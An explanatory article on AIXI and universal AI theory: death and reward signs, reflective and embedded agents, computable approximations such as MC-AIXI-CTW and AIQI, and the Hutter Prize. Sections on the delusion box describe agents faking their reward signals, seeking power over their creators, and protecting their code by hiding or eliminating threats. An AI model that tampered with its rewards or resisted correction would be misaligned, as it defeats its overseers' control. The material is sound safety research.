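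Because death always counts as 0, whether an agent avoids death or seeks it depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can expect a reward of 0.4 per round for ten more rounds. Living is worth 4, so the agent avoids an action that would kill it. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −6 and death is still worth 0, so the agent takes the fatal action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this shift would not change the agent's choices. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment and faces certain, immediate death. They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard, since the agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough, but they add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk.

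AIXI does not know its environment and can badly misjudge its chance of dying. If two hypotheses agree about everything except that one includes a 10 percent chance of death at every step, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, and 20 steps multiply them by about 0.12. Only the agent's death could favour the dangerous hypothesis over the safe one, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death on the path it actually takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still consider untried actions fatal, because an AIXI that never jumps off a cliff, for example, gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

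This complicates the argument that AIXI can learn to be careful from near misses. It can if a near miss leaves visible damage, but surviving a risk that leaves no trace makes it more confident that it is safe.

### The delusion box

An agent inside the world may also be able to tamper with its own reward signal. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box applies the program to whatever the environment sends and passes the result to the agent. The box's initial program leaves its input unchanged.

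Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI, each with a different utility function. They mostly offer arguments rather than proofs, and they assume each agent has already explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

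The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value, so it programs the box to produce those observations. If faking them takes 3 steps and doing the work takes 10, the agent will use the box even if it gives the box's existence a probability of only 2<sup>−7</sup>, less than 1 percent. The prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility from each correct forecast, programs the box to output a sequence that is easy to predict.

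Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It looks for observations that eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and it learns little about the environment behind the box from output it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that knows the true environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for general AI. It behaves as intended, but most designers want a system that does something other than collect information.

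In a second model, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeker with the box already receives the maximum reward, so all it can lose is the code that keeps the box running. Ring and Orseau argue that, under simplified conditions, the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. A goal-seeker might first protect itself by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Because the model puts their code in the environment, these agents have a reason to protect themselves, which AIXI lacks in the anvil problem. They are still only partly embedded, because an infinitely fast computer outside the world executes their code.

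### Utility in place of reward

Using the box is optimal by AIXI's own standard. AIXI maximises the numbers on its reward tape, and the Legg-Hutter measure counts the same numbers. The designer meant them to stand for something else, such as a clean room. Maximising the numbers produces the behaviour the designer wants as long as the agent can raise them only by cleaning, but the box gives it another way. Yudkowsky uses AIXI as a central illustration of an agent seizing control of its reward signal. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose.

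A natural repair replaces reward with a utility function over states of the world, as in Bostrom's ideal agent. A future in which the room is dirty but the camera shows a clean one would then score badly. The utility has to depend on the room itself, because Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, which had a utility function over observations, faked its observations.

AIXI's hypotheses don't share a way of representing the world. Each is a program that only has to turn actions into observations and rewards. One program might simulate particles, another might keep track of rooms and furniture, and a third might generate the camera images by a rule with no part that corresponds to a room. To score "the room is clean", a designer would need a procedure that finds the room inside every program, including programs that nobody has imagined. Admitting only programs with a labelled variable for the room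 would solve this, but the agent would then no longer consider every computable environment, and Hutter's claim depends on that generality.

*Value Under Ignorance* takes a smaller step by giving AIXI a utility function over complete histories of actions and observations, with or without rewards. It proves that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. Without such a condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first takes action 1 at time t, and 0 if it never does. Whatever time it chooses, it would do better by waiting one more step.

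With a general utility function, the designer must also decide what the missing probability means. If it means death, the designer must assign a utility to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying, and they propose that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. They explore a pessimistic rule that assigns it to the worst possible continuation.

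The choice can change what the agent does. In the environment where action 2 gives a reward of 2 and risks ending the interaction, the smallest possible reward is 1. The pessimistic rule therefore assigns the missing future a reward of 1 per step, so always choosing action 2 has a value of 4/3, and the risky policy now has a higher value than the safe one. The rule also removes the odd effect of shifting the rewards. In the ten-round example, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the value of living to −6, but it also lowers the worst continuation from 0 to −10, so the agent still prefers to live. When 0 is the smallest possible reward, the death and ignorance readings agree.

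Wyeth and Hutter say that the ignorance reading does not in itself justify pessimism, and that suitably rescaling the probabilities might be better. The theory also does not solve the delusion box problem, because a history contains the agent's observations and actions but not the actual state of the world. A designer could penalise the actions that reprogram the box, but would have to identify them in advance.

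### Worlds that contain the agent

Reflective oracles give a more complete mathematical answer to the problem that AIXI does not represent itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, introduced them in 2015. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a given machine will output 1 with a probability greater than p.

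The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when a machine's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the threshold p in the query. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, so its probability equals the threshold and the random answer is consistent.

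Reflective AIXI uses a mixture over machines with access to such an oracle. The oracle makes the agent's choices no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so the agent can reason about worlds that contain others like it. A computer can approximate at least one reflective oracle through a series of guesses that eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent approach, but they see a serious limitation in its assumption of unlimited computation, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. They are less convinced by Orseau and Ring's more radical 2012 model, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. In their view, that model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be clearly useful as a theory of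 intelligence.

Reflective AIXI still separates its own policy from the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, removes this separation. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate its actions as well as its observations. The agent is uncertain which universe it inhabits and therefore which policy it is running. It treats each action it considers as evidence about both.

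This changes how the agent plays against a similar agent. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who takes the other's choice as fixed always gains by defecting. Now suppose the agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability p. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p exceeds 5/7. With an exact copy, p is 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that universal priors always contain such links between agent and environment, because a program that uses the same code for two agents is shorter than one that describes them separately. Decision theorists have long disputed whether an agent should count its own choice as evidence in this way.

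In this theory, a reflective oracle provides the missing grain of truth by letting the agents' hypotheses include universes that contain those agents. Their predictions therefore converge to the truth, and each agent eventually plays a nearly best response to its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues also construct a new oracle that answers questions about the universal mixture. It leaves out the probability of programs that never produce output, whereas a reflective oracle may distribute that probability arbitrarily. With the new oracle, however, all agents must share one prior and can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

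An AIXI hypothesis can describe a blow to the head from an anvil after which the agent's actions no longer have any effect, but not one that changes how the agent chooses them. A universe in the embedded theory can describe both, because it also generates the actions. Whether the agent uses this information depends on how it plans. The version with an unlimited horizon replaces all its predicted future actions with the best ones, so it again assumes that nothing will interfere with its choices. A version that plans a few steps ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that could foresee the damage. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for some universal machines, planning a fixed number of steps ahead never converges to the best response, even in a computable environment.

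These agents still maximise a reward contained in their observations, so they too would have an incentive to use the delusion box. Dogmatic priors may be even more harmful, because an embedded agent can treat its own departure from its usual policy as evidence that it is in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent could safely modify its own algorithm or goals. Their ideal agents are uncomputable and must all consult the same oracle. Practical approximations will probably lack a grain of truth, and nobody yet knows how much of the theory's benefit would remain without it.

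## Do computable versions and data compression support the claim?

Nobody can test AIXI directly, because no program can compute its choices. The practical evidence comes from computable programs modelled on AIXI and from data compression, which measures how well a program predicts.

### AIXItl

A computer could approximate AIXI's calculation more and more closely, but it could never confirm which action is best, because a program that is still running might change the answer. Hutter therefore calls AIXI "only asymptotically computable".

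His 2003 report also describes AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Since a program could be selected for an inflated estimate, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward under AIXI's mixture. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within the limits that has such a proof, where intelligence is measured by comparing these estimates.

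Each cycle takes on the order of 2<sup>l</sup> × t computation steps. With l = 100, which is enough for about 13 characters of text, there are roughly 10<sup>30</sup> programs. If they ran one after another for a microsecond each, a single cycle would take about 40 million billion years. The search for proofs happens only once but takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

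The guarantee also leaves out any program that acts well but cannot prove what its actions are worth, which would include most neural networks. AIXItl may switch programs between cycles, so each program must be able to continue a strategy that another began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. Because the claims concern expected reward under AIXI's mixture, a bad prior would mislead AIXItl as well.

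Hutter measures AIXI's efficiency by how much experience it needs, and he considers separating this from computing time one of his key insights. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. A short program can recover the message from the public key by finding the key's prime factors, so AIXI would have very little to learn. The program would take impossibly long to run, but that doesn't count against AIXI by this measure. Hutter concedes that he seems to have moved the AI problem "just to a different level", but he thinks reducing the problem to questions of computation is progress.

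### MC-AIXI-CTW

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues presented the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces both halves of AIXI's formula with methods a desktop computer can run.

Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, replaces the mixture over all programs. The agent records its history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent bits. A simple tree might branch on whether the last bit was 1 and, if it wasn't, on whether the bit before it was. Each end point, or leaf, matches a pattern of recent bits and stores how many zeros and ones have followed that pattern. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is 0.875 after three ones and no zeros.

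The agent mixes all trees up to a maximum depth instead of choosing one, and gives smaller trees more weight. With a maximum depth of three, a tree that ignores the history has a weight of 1/2, and the tree just described has 1/32. There are 26 trees of depth three or less and 458,330 of depth five or less, so listing them soon becomes impossible. Context tree weighting avoids this by using a single large tree. At each branching point, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back. This produces exactly the same forecast as mixing all the trees separately, but the computation grows only in proportion to the depth.

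Monte Carlo tree search replaces full planning. Before each move, the agent uses its forecasts to simulate hundreds or thousands of possible futures, increasingly trying the actions that have led to the most reward. With enough simulations, its estimates approach those of full expectimax. But it looks only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, depending on the game, which is too short for many kinds of exploration to lead to more reward. Veness and colleagues therefore had it make random moves during training, which AIXI's formula does not need.

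The table lists the amount of training and search that Veness and colleagues found sufficient for optimal or nearly optimal play in eight small games, along with the resulting average reward per cycle. Scores cannot be compared between games because each game has its own rewards.

| Game | Task | Training cycles | Simulations per move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | Find the right cell out of four, with no useful observations | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 |
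| Cheese maze | Find the cheese, seeing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but listen while seated and stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | Reach one corner, with no useful observations | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 |
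| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Play poker with three cards against an equilibrium strategy | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two rival learning programs, and it did at least as well as both in every game. A much simpler planner, which averages random continuations of each possible first move, got almost the same scores in most games. It failed badly only in Extended Tiger, where it scored −0.97 and MC-AIXI-CTW scored 3.97. Veness and colleagues suggest that learning an accurate model mattered more in these games than planning several steps ahead.

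The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent was not given the layout of the maze and could sense only adjacent walls, ghosts and food in a direct line, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It gained 10 points for eating a pellet and lost 1 for each move and 50 for being caught. Veness and colleagues give the results only as charts, on scales that end at 2 points per cycle. The average score rose with more training, up to 250,000 cycles, and with more simulations. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors. Each cycle took up 26 bits of history and the trees used only the last 96 bits, so the agent's predictions were based on fewer than four moves.

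These experiments showed that one learning method derived from AIXI could learn several small games without being told the rules. It needed help from the researchers, who chose the memory length, planning depth and amount of random exploration separately for each game. The agent also lacks the generality that Hutter's claim depends on, because it considers only environments that a tree of limited depth can describe. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), the preprint of the same work, argues that the agent can come close to the best average reward, but only in environments with limited memory and fixed rules where it can always recover from mistakes. The experiments did not show that the approach scales, and Veness and colleagues called it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

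### Predicting instead of planning

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of two more recent designs that need no search. AIXI assumes that it will act optimally later, so it has to work out what those later actions would be. Self-AIXI instead learns to predict its own behaviour. It estimates how much reward each action would bring if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. That action may be better than the predicted one. Later predictions reflect the improvement, so small gains can add up to a good long-term policy.

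Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, criticise the original optimality proof for Self-AIXI for relying on unjustified assumptions. They prove that a version with occasional random actions becomes nearly optimal if its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy. They also introduce AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which has no model of the environment. It predicts the total reward that would follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction.

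The total reward over the next 66 cycles is not known until those cycles are over. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in turn, each used for cycles far enough apart that its earlier totals are already known. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best achievable. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each cycle counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. AIQI can then get within 0.1 of the optimum by using 104 predictors that forecast 66 cycles ahead and distinguish 1,000 levels of total reward, and by choosing at random in one cycle in 1,000.

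The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true distribution of its own future rewards, which depends on how AIQI behaves. Kim and Lee can satisfy this assumption with a reflective oracle, but no computer can run one exactly. As with other asymptotic guarantees, an agent can also ruin itself through random actions and still meet the standard.

AIQI can also misjudge an action after observing another player. Suppose each episode gives a reward of 1 for choosing action 1 every time, 0 for starting with action 1 and then deviating, and 0.2 for starting with anything else. If AIQI observes a player who starts with action 1 but completes the sequence only one time in ten, it learns a value of 0.1 for that start and avoids it. That is the value of starting with action 1 and then continuing like the other player. An agent with a model of the environment could work out that it should keep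 choosing action 1.

Kim and Lee tested a computable AIQI against MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the small games that Veness and colleagues used in 2011: rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. Both agents used context tree weighting. AIQI did better with the same limited computing time because it did not have to simulate futures, although MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation.

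### Large predictors

Genewein and colleagues take Self-AIXI and AIQI as evidence that a good predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. They connect this to how companies build language models. Pretraining adjusts a neural network's parameters so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next in an enormous amount of text. Internet text comes from many sources and involves many tasks, so a network that predicts all of it well has to find many kinds of regularities. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit planning to the predictor.

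The argument makes the success of pretraining less surprising, but it is weak evidence for AIXI. It assumes a sufficiently expressive network and a powerful enough training method. A model can also predict text well without weighing every computable hypothesis or giving the simplest ones the weights that AIXI would. Genewein and colleagues say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and that it is an open question how far current agents carry out the planning half of the recipe.

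They also acknowledge that the theory of universal AI was arguably not the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show an engineer how to build a modern engine. However, an engineer can measure how close an engine comes to the thermodynamic limit, whereas nobody can compute AIXI's score.

### How prediction becomes compression

Any program that predicts can also compress. If it gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, a technique called arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. A symbol predicted at 0.5 takes 1 bit and one predicted at 0.9 takes 0.152 bits, so 1,000 symbols take about 1,000 bits in the first case and 152 in the second. Wrong predictions take more bits. If a program gives 0.9 to one of two symbols each time and is right 900 times out of 1,000, the 100 errors take 3.32 bits each and bring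 the total to about 469 bits.

To recover the file, the decompressor runs the same predictor on the symbols already decoded, so it gets the same forecasts. It then uses the stored bits to identify the next symbol. Pretraining also minimises the number of bits needed to encode the training text, though it doesn't count the size of the network.

### The Hutter Prize

Hutter launched a compression contest in 2006 to encourage research on general AI. It originally used 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and had a fund of €50,000. In *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, Bowery (2020) announced an increase to €500,000 and a file ten times as large, enwik9, which he described as roughly the amount of text a person can read in a lifetime. Bowery considers the contest an advance on the Turing test because it rewards gradual improvement, whereas a chatbot taking the Turing test either fools a human or fails.

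Hutter Prize contestants must reproduce the one-gigabyte file exactly. The score includes the size of the software as well as the compressed file, since otherwise a contestant could store the Wikipedia text in the decompressor. Programs may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space, but no graphics processors. The time limit depends on the machine's speed and is about 49 hours on one of the official test computers. An entry that makes the total 2 percent smaller than the record earns 2 percent of the fund. The minimum improvement is 1 percent, and the fund does not shrink when someone wins.

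The latest record on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page is 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix and won €7,950. The record is about one ninth of the original size and 5 percent below the 2019 baseline. It equals 0.89 bits per character, the result the program would get if it gave each correct character a probability of about 0.54.

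### Does compression measure intelligence?

Hutter argues in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's list of questions and answers, that a program has to find regularities in data to compress it, and that the same regularities help it predict what comes next. His example is a passage about web documents with twelve words removed. Some of the words can be guessed by matching patterns, but others require knowledge of grammar, counting or markup languages. He thinks a program that can fill such gaps as well as a person should be regarded as having the same understanding.

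Language models support part of this argument. Training them to predict text, which amounts to training them to compress it, has produced systems that can do many other things. But the strongest models could not win the Hutter Prize. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the website gwern.net, argues that its rules exclude the huge models and datasets behind recent progress. If one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits per character, it must compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size, and enwik9 is a thousandth of a terabyte. The essay concludes that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years.

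Hutter points out that a compressor can start with an untrained network and train it as it reads. The decompressor can repeat the same training, so the trained network does not have to be stored and only the short program counts towards the score. Large networks have achieved record compression of enwik9 this way, but they are too slow for the contest, which allows 49 hours per gigabyte. A program therefore has to process more than 5,000 characters per second without a graphics processor. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* cites a network by the programmer Fabrice Bellard that used a graphics processor and beat CMIX, a leading conventional compressor, on the same file. The computing limits thus exclude even networks that learn only from enwik9, in addition to those trained on other data, which the size rule excludes.

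Removing the size rule would create a different problem, because a large model's training data may already include the test text. The essay suggests testing how well models predict future edits to Wikipedia instead. This would test large predictors more fairly, but it would still test only prediction.

A compressor does not choose goals or take actions. Hutter accepts that prediction has to be combined with decision theory, which AIXI does through rewards and expectimax. A compression score does not measure how well a program makes decisions. It also counts every bit equally, so a program can gain as much from predicting punctuation as from predicting a fact that an important decision depends on.

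Even perfect compression of an agent's own experience would not show that it acts well. In the earlier example, the agent that goes left for 100 rounds receives a reward of 0.5 each time. It could compress that history into a very short description, yet still have received only half the available reward.
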